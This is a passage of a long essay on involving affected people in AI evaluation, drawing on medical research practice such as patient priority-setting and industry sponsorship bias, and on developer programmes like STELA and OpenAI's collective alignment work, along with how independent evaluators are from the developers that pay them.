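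The six years of inaction after 1996 suggest that fatigue would at least have taken longer to become a standard measure without the patients. But doctors working on axial spondyloarthritis, a related disease of the spine, had added a question about fatigue to a standard questionnaire on their own initiative. *Assessing fatigue in adults with axial spondyloarthritis*, a systematic review of fatigue measures, found no study in which patients had been partners in evaluating them. It also found that nobody had established what "fatigue" meant in the doctors' question. Doctors can evidently think to ask about fatigue without patients' help, but they may not investigate it closely.

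### Choosing the questions: the James Lind Alliance

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, involves patients at an earlier stage, when researchers decide what to study. It has supported more than two hundred "priority setting partnerships", usually on one condition each, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the questions that most need an answer. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, describe the procedure:

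1. The partnership surveys patients, carers and clinicians with an open request, such as "What questions about asthma would you like to see answered by research?"
2. An information specialist merges similar questions and removes any that a reliable, up-to-date review has already answered.
3. Patients, carers and clinicians vote on the rest, usually online over a month or two, which leaves a shortlist of up to 30.
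4. At a workshop, small groups rank the shortlist in up to three rounds. The organisers combine the rankings after each round and change who is in which group at least once. Everyone then agrees on a top ten.

A neutral facilitator keeps professionals from doing all the talking. Changing the groups probably also reduces consensus collusion, since people who have just agreed on a view have to defend it to others who haven't.

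Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with those in a random sample of trials that recruited patients in the UK over roughly the same period. The table uses the figures in their erratum (2015).

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
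| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, services and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The gap between the partnerships and the non-commercial trials is more informative than the gap between the partnerships and drug companies' trials, because publicly and charitably funded researchers have no product to sell. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers and that drug trials are easier to design. In asthma, patients and clinicians were very enthusiastic about studying breathing exercises, and a funder then paid for a randomised trial of them.

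The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in what people care about, though. The partnerships drop questions that reviews have already answered, and questions about drugs are more likely to have answers because so many trials test drugs. The remaining questions would lean towards non-drug treatments even if patients cared equally about both. Patients and clinicians also set the priorities together, so the priorities do not show what patients alone would have chosen.

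Each of the Alliance's partnerships raises its own funds, which cannot be commercial, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. A drug company therefore cannot pay for the process that decides which questions about its drugs matter. Openness about participants' vested interests is also among the Alliance's main values, as *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* notes. But the funding rule doesn't require companies to act on the resulting list of questions, and the last column of the table suggests that they mostly ignore it.

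### Whether involvement improves a trial

Fatigue and breathing exercises are successes chosen in hindsight. For more systematic evidence, Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, looked for every study that compared recruitment to clinical trials with and without some form of patient or public involvement, and found 26.

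Seven randomised studies with usable data gave a combined odds ratio of 1.16 for the effect of patient involvement on enrolment (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If a trial invited 1,000 patients and would normally enrol 100, involvement would add about 14, with a plausible range of one to 30. The effect on keeping patients in a trial was unclear. The odds ratio was also 1.16, but its confidence interval of 0.33 to 4.14 is compatible with large harm or large benefit.

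Adding 12 non-randomised studies raised the odds ratio for enrolment to 1.87, but all 12 had a serious or critical risk of bias, and their results varied widely. In one, Catholic churches designed and ran the recruitment of Mexican Americans to a diabetes prevention programme, and the odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In another, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were less than half those with recruitment through the health system. The researchers thought people might not want others in their congregation to know about their illness, which would mean that the churches' closeness to the community discouraged enrolment.

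Involvement seemed to work much better when at least one of the people involved had lived with the condition (an odds ratio of 3.14, compared with 1.07 when nobody had). This would support choosing people for their experience, not just as members of the public. But this result comes mostly from the weaker studies, which differed in many other ways, and Crocker and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

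The review also counted some very slight forms of involvement, such as asking women in a health study to recruit their husbands. In most of the randomised studies, patients or members of the public had helped with the information for potential recruits, often with designers or other experts. Only one randomised study of enrolment tested involvement by itself. In that study, a focus group of Gulf War veterans edited the information sheet for a trial of treatments for veterans' illnesses, and the edits made no significant difference to enrolment. Involvement by itself did better in a randomised study of retention. Community members supported women in a trial on abnormal cervical smears, and the odds that a woman attended every follow-up visit were 2.5 times as high as with the usual reminders and incentives alone.

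None of the 26 studies tested what happens when patients help choose the research question or design the trial, so the review provides little evidence about sharing decisions. Enrolment is also a poor measure of validity, because a trial can recruit quickly and still measure the wrong thing. The best quantitative evidence in health research is therefore about improved enrolment, which an AI evaluator hardly needs. The evidence that patients improve measurement consists mainly of cases like OMERACT.

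### The case that co-production costs too much

Health researchers often use *co-production* to mean research in which outsiders share the work. In *The dark side of coproduction*, Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) argue that funders spend millions of pounds on it without knowing what it achieves, and that its advocates rarely mention the drawbacks.

Involving patients as research partners takes money for travel and meeting rooms, and it takes time from people who have other jobs. Researchers have to manage conflicts they have no training for and may publish less. In the experience of Oliver and colleagues, this work often goes to junior researchers, women and people of colour. Participants can lose out too if researchers use only the comments that suit them.

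The most serious problems affect the findings. Confident people can dominate a group while it still appears equal. Partners may use the research to justify decisions they have already made, press researchers to word the results in a certain way, or stop them from publishing unwelcome ones. Oliver and colleagues therefore advise less co-production when the findings are likely to be controversial, when partners have conflicts of interest that are hard to manage, or when the main question is whether a programme works at all. They favour more co-production when a programme still needs to be defined and tested. Their list of problems comes partly from their own experience, and they do not estimate how often each one occurs.

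Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, reply that Oliver and colleagues define co-production so broadly that it covers almost any collaboration. Many of the dangers come from working with powerful partners, such as officials responsible for the programme under study. Williams and colleagues object to using these dangers as an argument against working with patients, who seldom have the power to suppress a report. This is their best point, and it applies to AI. When a developer and a group of disabled users both help to evaluate a chatbot, the developer has a product to protect and can withhold results, which is a reason to limit the developer's role rather than the users'.

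Williams and colleagues also argue that conflict and overwork result from bad practice and the way universities treat this kind of research, and are not inherent in co-production. This is less convincing, because if bad practice is common, someone planning a project has to allow for it, whatever its cause. They add that co-production is cheap compared with international research collaborations, partly because patients often donate their time, a practice Williams and colleagues regret. Donated time shifts some of the cost of the research to patients.

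The two sides disagree most deeply about what would justify co-production. Oliver and colleagues want evidence that it improves research or policy. Williams and colleagues answer that people have a democratic claim to influence research about them, with or without such evidence. Heron made much the same argument from political rights. This argument can justify giving people a vote, but it can't show whether the resulting measure is accurate, which anyone who relies on a safety score also needs to know.

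### Recording what patients decided

Research papers often state that patients "were involved" without explaining what they did. In 2017, a group of researchers and patients published a checklist to make such statements more informative. It is called GRIPP2, the second version of the Guidance for Reporting Involvement of Patients and the Public. Its short form has five items: the aim of the involvement, the methods, the results, how much the involvement influenced the study, and critical reflections on what went well or badly.

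*Patients’ experience of a novel interdisciplinary nurse-led self-management intervention (INSELMA)*, a Danish arthritis study that followed the guidance, describes patients' involvement in enough detail for readers to judge it for themselves. It reports that two patients with rheumatoid arthritis belonged to the project group. They helped develop the treatment and the interview guide, helped interpret the interviews, and commented on and accepted the final manuscript. These details indicate that the patients had a real part in choosing the questions, interpreting the answers and deciding what to publish, but they don't show whether the patients could have overruled anyone.

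The short form has no item on who had the final say, so researchers can complete it properly without reporting this. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, are more open about it than most. Their trial in Türkiye tested a short talk in which nurses told patients awaiting surgery that AI may support doctors but does not replace them. A table matches each contribution from patients and the public with the change it led to. For example, after advisers commented on wording that made AI sound too certain, the researchers banned nurses from saying that AI is always accurate. They also state that the advisers were consulted and did not alter the outcomes or the analysis plan.

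Even this table leaves out what may be the most consequential thing the public contributors did. The paper mentions elsewhere that they helped the researchers judge that a fall of two points on the anxiety scale was enough to be meaningful, and the size of the trial depended on that judgment.

Researchers can also complete the checklist too late. Pearson, Martindale and colleagues (*Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Conference Birmingham 2018*, 2018) built a new fatigue questionnaire with five patients and applied GRIPP2 afterwards. By then, people may not remember who suggested what. A dated log of each disagreement and how the group settled it would be more reliable, and an AI evaluator could easily keep one alongside the numbered versions of a rubric.

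One project that used the short form also came fairly close to Heron and Reason's method. At Imperial College London, researchers and health professionals worked with 30 patients and members of the public on a guide to AI in healthcare. *Participatory evaluation of the process of co-producing resources for the public* (Teodorowski, Gleason and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project's members then studied their own collaboration. Researchers, evaluators and public contributors could all take photographs to represent their experience, and at a joint meeting they arranged the photographs into a picture of their shared experience. The same people were both co-researchers and co-subjects, and four of the public contributors became co-authors. However, they completed only one round, and their search for common experiences made it easy to overlook a member who was unhappy. The evaluation shows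 that people valued the work, but not whether their guide explains AI better than one written by researchers alone.

### What carries over to AI

A developer may replace a chatbot several times in four years, the time that passed between the patients' first complaint about fatigue and the vote to measure it. Treatments for arthritis changed too, but researchers could use the same fatigue scale for a new drug and an exercise class. An AI model corresponds to the treatment, and the circumstances of people's lives, which change more slowly, correspond to the disease. In the fictional example of the benefits chatbot, "advice to give up money one is entitled to" would still be a harm after the office had replaced both models. The prompts would become outdated sooner, and the list of harms might too, because a chatbot that could submit claims by itself could harm people without giving any advice.

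The filter would also work well for measures of AI harm. Evaluators could have raters judge the same answers twice. They could also give a chatbot out-of-date benefit rules and see whether its score for bad advice gets worse. This is easier than in medicine, where researchers may not make patients ill to test a questionnaire. Evaluators could also calculate how well existing harm scores predict the new one, as long as they allow for random error. A measure that affected people designed would then have to pass the same tests as any other, and would be harder to dismiss.

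Patients' authority extends only in part to people affected by AI. A patient is the best judge of how tired she is, and a blood test cannot prove her wrong, whereas a benefit claimant can be wrong about the law. Fatigue was therefore an especially favourable case for letting affected people decide what to measure.

Health research also has institutions that AI evaluation would have to create or borrow. Britain's National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, expects the researchers it funds to involve patients, and the James Lind Alliance keeps commercial money out of its partnerships. OMERACT's recommendation had influence because regulators and drug companies were already using its core set. If ten benefit claimants wrote an equally good measure, it would change little unless a regulator, a large customer or the developers agreed to use it.

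## How much companies let participants decide: surveys and programme reviews

Governments, charities and international bodies have long advised companies to involve outsiders when they build AI systems. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared that advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, but excluded companies' own guidance. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involvement as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people a system affects, and 15 as a way to let the public scrutinise the system. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

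### Whom developers involve, and who decides

Most questions concerned one system the respondent had worked on. When asked who sets the scope of involvement, 44% named the developer team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team (they could name more than one). Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. The main reasons for involving people were commercial, namely to understand their needs (58%) and to make a product that better fitted customers' expectations (41%). Giving a say to the people the system affects was a reason for 11%.

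The people affected by an AI system are not always its users. For example, when an employer uses software to score job applications, the applicants do not use it themselves. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Respondents who expected the system to affect the group | Respondents who involved the group | Share involving the group among those who expected an effect |
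|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 75% | 58% | 62% |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 14% |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 8% |

In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only six of the 42 respondents who expected an effect on non-users had involved them, compared with eight of the other 88. Kallina and colleagues conclude that whether a system affected a group had no bearing on whether developers involved it. The survey is too small to establish that, since the true gap between the two shares could easily be ten percentage points.

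The figures also count any kind of involvement. The most common forms were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after the company has decided on a system's purpose and main features. In a usability test, a benefits claimant could say that a chatbot's answers were confusing, but nobody would ask her whether the test should also measure bad advice. So at most the 11% who involved affected non-users shared decisions with them, and the true figure is probably much lower.

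None of the ten interviewees had set a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own or a client's management had imposed the purpose, and three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with managers' or colleagues' personal beliefs. Nearly half found it hard to get the company to act on what outsiders had told them.

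The sample has limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The survey covers many kinds of AI work, from internal business tools to consumer products, and provides little evidence about the few companies that train the largest models. Its questions were about development in general, not evaluation. Because the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, it probably attracted people already interested in the subject, so the low figures are, if anything, too high.

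Kallina and colleagues recommend legal pressure. In their survey, 17% of respondents in regulated industries had involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 2% elsewhere. The gap for affected non-users was similar (17% and 5%), but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. There was no sign of a gap for the general public (3% and 5%). Regulation may therefore lead companies to consult more experts without giving affected people any more say, unless the rules specifically mention affected people.

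### What participants could change in earlier projects

Earlier studies looked more closely at what participants could change. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Fernando Delgado and three colleagues reviewed 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its outputs. Eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them give input on the model, for example on which data it should use or how high a score should trigger a decision. In 74 projects the leaders chose the participants, and only 18 went back to the same people more than once.

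No project let participants decide against using AI. This is partly because of how the reviewers searched for papers, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. But participants also had no early say in how their own participation would work, which the search would not explain.

Many of the 12 authors the reviewers interviewed had wanted to do more. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. They also said that full participation would mean participants coming to the office and making every decision, which would leave them no life of their own. The reviewers call that a straw man, and cooperative inquiry doesn't require it, since a group can give informed assent at a meeting every few weeks.

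For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The approach interviewees mentioned most often was consultation, generally with specialists rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

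Most of the interviewees were interested in participation, but few could describe a participatory project they had worked on. Some may have kept quiet to protect their employers, so companies may have done more than the interviewees described. One interviewee recalled a project whose team had to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An interviewee in Kallina and colleagues' study described similar pressure. These two accounts show that a company can consult people without being open to the result, though they don't show how common this is.

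### Developers' programmes for public input

Some leading developers have since asked the public how chatbots should behave. Their programmes mostly produce rules for models instead of tests, but an evaluator can use a rule, such as one against guessing a user's ethnicity, to decide what counts as a failure.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran one of the first. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, describe a process with four stages:

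1. Specialists in online abuse listed themes, one language model generated conversations about them by provoking another, and the researchers picked out ambiguous examples.
2. Forty-four people in the United States rated and discussed the conversations in eight 90-minute groups. Each group consisted of women, Latino people, African Americans or Southeast Asians.
3. Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules.
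4. Outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to the comments.

Participants joined only in the second stage. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant said the chatbot should have said that it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could. The researchers turned comments like this into rules. Participants could influence the material only once, when the first group from each community named missing themes and the researchers added them for the second group. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, since participants did not propose rules or use the chatbot themselves.

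The resulting rules differed from those that Anthropic had written for Claude, DeepMind for Sparrow and Meta for Llama 2. When the researchers sorted the rules by theme, impartiality accounted for 21% of the entries in the community's list, but no more than 4% in any developer's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% in the community's list and between 31% and 73% in the developers' lists. The difference on harm is hard to interpret because the researchers had removed the most toxic conversations to protect participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxic speech.

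Bergman and colleagues left to future work the questions of how developers could use the rules and whether the rules would reduce harm better than the developers' own. As published, STELA was a consultation that produced a research paper, with no commitment to change a product.

OpenAI gave outsiders more freedom. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. A committee of employees and outside experts chose ten, which received $100,000 each. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on how a chatbot should handle divisive subjects such as vaccines, and each guideline had the support of over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Every one of its sessions included a few people who objected strongly to any restriction on what a chatbot may answer, and they were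 outvoted.

Moats and Ganguly reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and heard from about half of the teams. OpenAI's call for proposals set important limits. It required experiments with at least 500 people, favoured online methods, and suggested a system in which people vote on statements. Most teams collected general principles for a single all-purpose model and did not ask people what problems they had with AI. The teams told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI did not try to steer them within the limits of the call.

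The teams therefore made decisions about method, and participants' votes could determine what a team recommended, but OpenAI had said from the start that the pilot was not binding, so it was free to ignore the recommendations. Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX called such exercises "market research". That is a fair objection to the word "democratic", although a company can learn a good deal from market research. Many teams had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI did set up a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024 to build public input into its systems, and it seems to have invited members of at least two of the grant teams to work with it.

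Anthropic also used public votes to produce a "constitution", or list of principles for a model, according to *CALMA* (2025), a paper on how to choose values for language models. People voted on one another's statements on the platform Polis, and the company again turned the public's input into the final text.

### OpenAI's 2025 survey of model behaviour

The Collective Alignment work led to a larger consultation on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants saw between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, but they did not read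 the Model Spec. They also scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own, which let them say what a good evaluation should look for.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they agreed with the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

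Researchers and a language model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to the document's highest-ranking rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

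This consultation had a visible effect, which the earlier programmes could not show. OpenAI also released the data, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation or use the participants' rubrics to build their own tests. But the participants did not share in any of the decisions the five checks cover. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. The disabled contributors to Microsoft's *DisaBench* had more authority, because they could in effect veto a category of harm.

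### Speed, cost, scale and confidentiality

Companies have some good reasons for limiting participation. The best one OpenAI gives is that some risks don't show up in individual conversations. A person comparing two answers to a political question may reasonably prefer the more persuasive one, without considering what happens if someone uses the model to persuade millions of voters. OpenAI's reviewers took such risks into account, but only after the participants had finished. In a cooperative inquiry, the specialists would have explained the problem to the group before it decided.

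A company also has to answer for what its product does, so it can reasonably keep the final say over a model's behaviour, but that doesn't justify keeping the final say over what an evaluation measures. In the fictional benefits example, the claimants could decide that the test must count bad advice, and the developer could still decide whether and how to reduce it.

If a company releases new models every few months, an inquiry that starts once a model is ready for testing will finish too late to affect that model's release. Developers could avoid most of this problem by having a group work on definitions and rubrics between releases.

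Cost matters more to some companies than to others. OpenAI's ten grants came to $1 million, more than fifty times the $18,000 that the claimants' imaginary inquiry would pay participants. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that many of their coworkers had no background in social science or experience of working with communities, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for participation. Some also worried about exploiting people in a project they could not do properly. Small companies have even fewer resources for this work, and three of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed worked at firms with fewer than 25 employees.

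One argument for consulting people at scale is that a few dozen participants cannot speak for hundreds of millions of users. In its call for proposals, OpenAI accepted that online methods might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly doubt that companies have to choose between scale and these benefits. One grant team held video calls in which a chatbot facilitated while three or four people made decisions together, and a company could run many such calls at once. Participants mostly enjoyed the calls, though the chatbot was sometimes clumsy. Another team found chatbots too deferential to ask hard follow-up questions, which is a serious weakness in a facilitator meant to prevent consensus collusion.

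It is also hard for people to say how a general-purpose model might harm them if nobody knows what they will use it for. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms had lacked focus and that the company had not found it useful. The obvious remedy is to choose a specific use, as Johnson and colleagues did with pictures of guide canes and Hamna and colleagues with health questions.

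Moats and Ganguly tried this in a small, informal session with teachers in Kolkata, who asked ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected the teachers to complain about Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but they did not mind. One teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, its questions would become so similar that students could predict them. A developer could test for that by generating a few thousand quizzes and counting repeated questions.

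Confidentiality is harder to deal with. People who help interpret an unreleased model's results may learn things that competitors would like to know, or details of its safeguards that could help others get around them. A confidentiality agreement could cover such details and still leave the group free to discuss the scores. But some practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said companies also worry about how publicity for this kind of work would affect their reputation. If an agreement covered everything that might embarrass the company, participants would have no real say in what the company published.

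## Independence from the developer that pays

An evaluation is independent of a developer if the people who run it can reach and publish conclusions the developer dislikes. The developer may still pay for the work, host it and answer the evaluators' questions, but it may not decide what they find or who gets to read their findings. In practice, developers that pay for an evaluation tend to control other aspects of it too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs public tests of AI models, told a workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

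What the developer could have done to stop or soften an unwelcome finding is a better guide to evaluators' independence than whether their report is favourable. Evaluators who are free to criticise a product sometimes like it, so a favourable report can't show whether they were free. A critical report is better evidence, but it shows only that the developer tolerated that criticism on that occasion.

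### Where a developer can influence the result

Suppose that in the fictional benefits example, the company that makes model X pays the ten claimants to test it. The company suspects that X talks people out of claiming money they are entitled to, and would prefer that the report not mention this. It has eight other points of control over the study, so it doesn't need to alter any scores.

A developer that pays for a study can bias it by choosing the topic. If its system insults people less often than a rival's does, even an honest study of insults would make the developer look good. Nobody would think it odd for the developer to choose the topic, because developers, executives and lawyers usually set the scope of outside involvement, as Kallina and colleagues' survey found. The developer can also control recruitment. For a study of benefits advice, it could leave out a claimants' charity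 that has criticised it before and invite people who have claimed one simple payment for years, few of whom will know enough to recognise bad advice.

Pay matters more to the claimants than it would to a consulting firm. Each expects $1,800, and if the company pays only after accepting the report, a claimant has to consider whether raising an objection could cost them money they need for rent.

Once the work begins, the company controls access to X and could withdraw it after three weeks, or supply a more cautious version than the one the public uses. Confidentiality terms can do more damage, since a clause that covers "commercially sensitive information" could cover how often X gives bad advice. If the company also owns the data, the claimants can't rescore the saved answers later or show them to another researcher. The company could even train its next model on the group's prompts and rubric,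 so that it passes this test without giving better advice outside it.

The company may have a right to approve the report before publication. Even if it can only ask for a delay, six months may be enough for it to replace X and call the findings out of date. Finally, the company decides whether to hire the group again. Claimants who hope for a second contract may soften their report without being asked, so no letter or contract clause will show why they did it.

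Heron and Reason's rules do little to make a group independent of the developer that pays for its work, because they bind only the group's members. A group could share every decision equally among its members and still depend completely on the company. A claimant who signs a confidentiality agreement and then publishes a dissent may face a lawsuit.

### One company behind several leading studies

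Microsoft researchers wrote or co-wrote several of the most detailed participatory studies of 2026, including *DisaBench*, the New York workshops on erasure and the comparison of community rubrics with GPT-4o's. They also worked on the Indian health benchmark in 2025.

This does not show that the results are biased. The New York workshops exposed gaps in a definition that one of the researchers had helped to write. The rubric study showed that GPT-4o, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, approved too many bad pictures. *DisaBench* ranked Microsoft's own Phi-4 as the least harmful of three models, but its raters did not know which model had written which answer, so they could hardly have favoured Phi-4 on purpose. Hiding the models' names does not prevent bias in the choice of models and harms, however, and the team acknowledges that it may have had a motive to define harms in ways that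 suited its employer.

The concentration of this work at Microsoft is more of a problem for the research that was never done. A company's managers decide which questions its researchers have time for, and none of these studies asked participants whether the company should withdraw a product. Much of this work would also stop if Microsoft lost interest. Other developers deserve more criticism than Microsoft, because they have published less that anyone could check. It would be sensible for a university or community organisation to repeat one of the studies, with its own choice of harms and models, before anyone relies on these methods.

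### What money did in medicine and programme evaluation

Researchers have compared company-funded medical studies with other medical studies for decades. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A ratio above 1 in the table means the result was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

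| Result | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The authors' conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The findings on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

About 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find that a treatment worked if 50 of every 100 other studies did. The figure for harms would be the closest comparison to AI evaluation, but it is too uncertain to show whether sponsored studies differ from others.

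Sponsors choose which trials to fund and have good reason to pick the drugs most likely to work, so some of the difference may be innocent. But that selection does not explain why the conclusions in sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues also found that the standard checks for bias, on matters such as randomisation and blinding, could not account for the difference. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers thought sponsors could influence a study through the framing of its question, its design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting, and the wording of its conclusions. A company that compares its new drug with too low a dose of an old one can run an otherwise flawless trial and get a misleading answer, much as X's maker can by testing only for insults.

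Partial funding from elsewhere may make research more independent of the developer that pays for it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference, as results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of trials that did so and 84.0% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All these percentages are probably higher than in ordinary trials, because the study covers only the most cited trials and successful treatments get cited more.

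Patient groups are a closer parallel to people affected by AI than trial researchers are. Drug companies gave more than £57 million to 508 patient organisations in the UK between 2012 and 2016, according to *Under-reported relationship*. A systematic review, *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, found 20 studies of such organisations' funding. In the typical questionnaire survey, 62% of organisations reported industry money, and in the typical survey of their websites, 75% did. Two other studies, of people who spoke publicly in drug regulators' proceedings, found that 25% and 19% of them had financial ties to the industry.

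*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) found that few patient groups have a policy on corporate sponsorship. The few studies that compared groups' positions with their funding suggest that funded groups tend to take the sponsor's side. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* counts four such studies and offers two explanations. Groups may find it hard to criticise a company that funds them, and companies may prefer to fund groups that already agree with them. The studies can't separate the two, but either would let a developer influence the group in an AI evaluation, the first through pay and the hope of more work and the second through recruitment.

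Groups that take money from industry don't always depend on it. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most patient organisations do not depend financially on industry, although a few in the UK rely on it heavily. An organisation with many donors can afford to lose one, but ten claimants who came together for a single study have no donor except the developer.

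Professional evaluators, who assess things like school programmes and charities, also come under pressure. In *You Want Me to Do What?* (2013), Michael Morris and Brooke Clark surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association, and 42% said that someone had pressed them to misrepresent findings. The pressure came most often from whoever had commissioned the evaluation, usually because they wanted a more positive report. The survey counted everyone who had felt pressure, including some who will have resisted it, and evaluators with a bad experience may have been keener to answer. Still, the respondents had professional training and a written code of ethics, which claimants evaluating for the first time would lack.

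### A stake in the answer

Some critics would say that affected people should not judge a system at all, whoever pays them. Evaluators argued about this in the 1990s, after the anthropologist David Fetterman proposed *empowerment evaluation*, in which the people in a programme assess it themselves. They agree on its mission, rate how well they are doing, and plan improvements, while a trained evaluator coaches them.

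Michael Scriven, a philosopher who had helped to establish evaluation as a discipline, argued in *Empowerment Evaluation Examined* (1997) that people with a stake in a programme could not judge it credibly. Staff have jobs to protect, and an evaluator who coaches them for months comes to share their hopes. Scriven also worried that the people the programme is supposed to serve would have too little say. He accepted self-evaluation as a useful supplement to outside evaluation but not as a replacement for it.

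Fetterman replied that no evaluator is neutral, and that a programme can have both an empowerment evaluation and an external one. He also said that participants are often harder on their own programme than an outsider would be, because they know it better and want it to work. This last claim is believable when the evaluation is for the participants' own use. A teacher looking for ways to improve her literacy course may judge it severely, but she has good reason to be gentler if a funder will use the report to decide whether to close the course. Scriven is right about the second case, which a published safety score resembles much more than the first.

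Scriven's objection applies less directly to affected people, though. The claimants did not build the chatbot, and their jobs do not depend on it. They are the consumers he thought an evaluation should serve. He worried most about evaluators in the position of the developer's own testers.

The claimants have a stake that could bias them. They may want the chatbot to fail because they would prefer human advisers, or they may flag correct refusals as bad advice. They would then be independent of the developer but not neutral. A statistician with no opinion about benefits could have the opposite problem if half her income came from the developer.

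Bias from having a stake in the results and dependence on the company that pays need different remedies. A group can address bias by letting outsiders check its work and by having members score answers without knowing which model wrote them. These measures don't prevent the company from stopping the report. A guaranteed right to publish would prevent that, but it wouldn't correct a biased rubric.

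People also easily underestimate their own bias. For this reason, Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026) decided not to involve people such as university officials in their review of 48 publications, *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*. About half of those publications described conflicts that did not involve money, most often to do with prestige and reputation. Community leaders can have such conflicts too, for example if exposing a famous company would make them well known. The report of an inquiry should therefore state what its members stood to gain or lose, including from a bad result for the developer.

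### METR and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, has worked under a developer's terms. Its staff are technical specialists, and its largest recent study, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, has little to do with harm to communities. But METR is well known and its approval is valuable, so a group of claimants is unlikely to get better terms than METR did.

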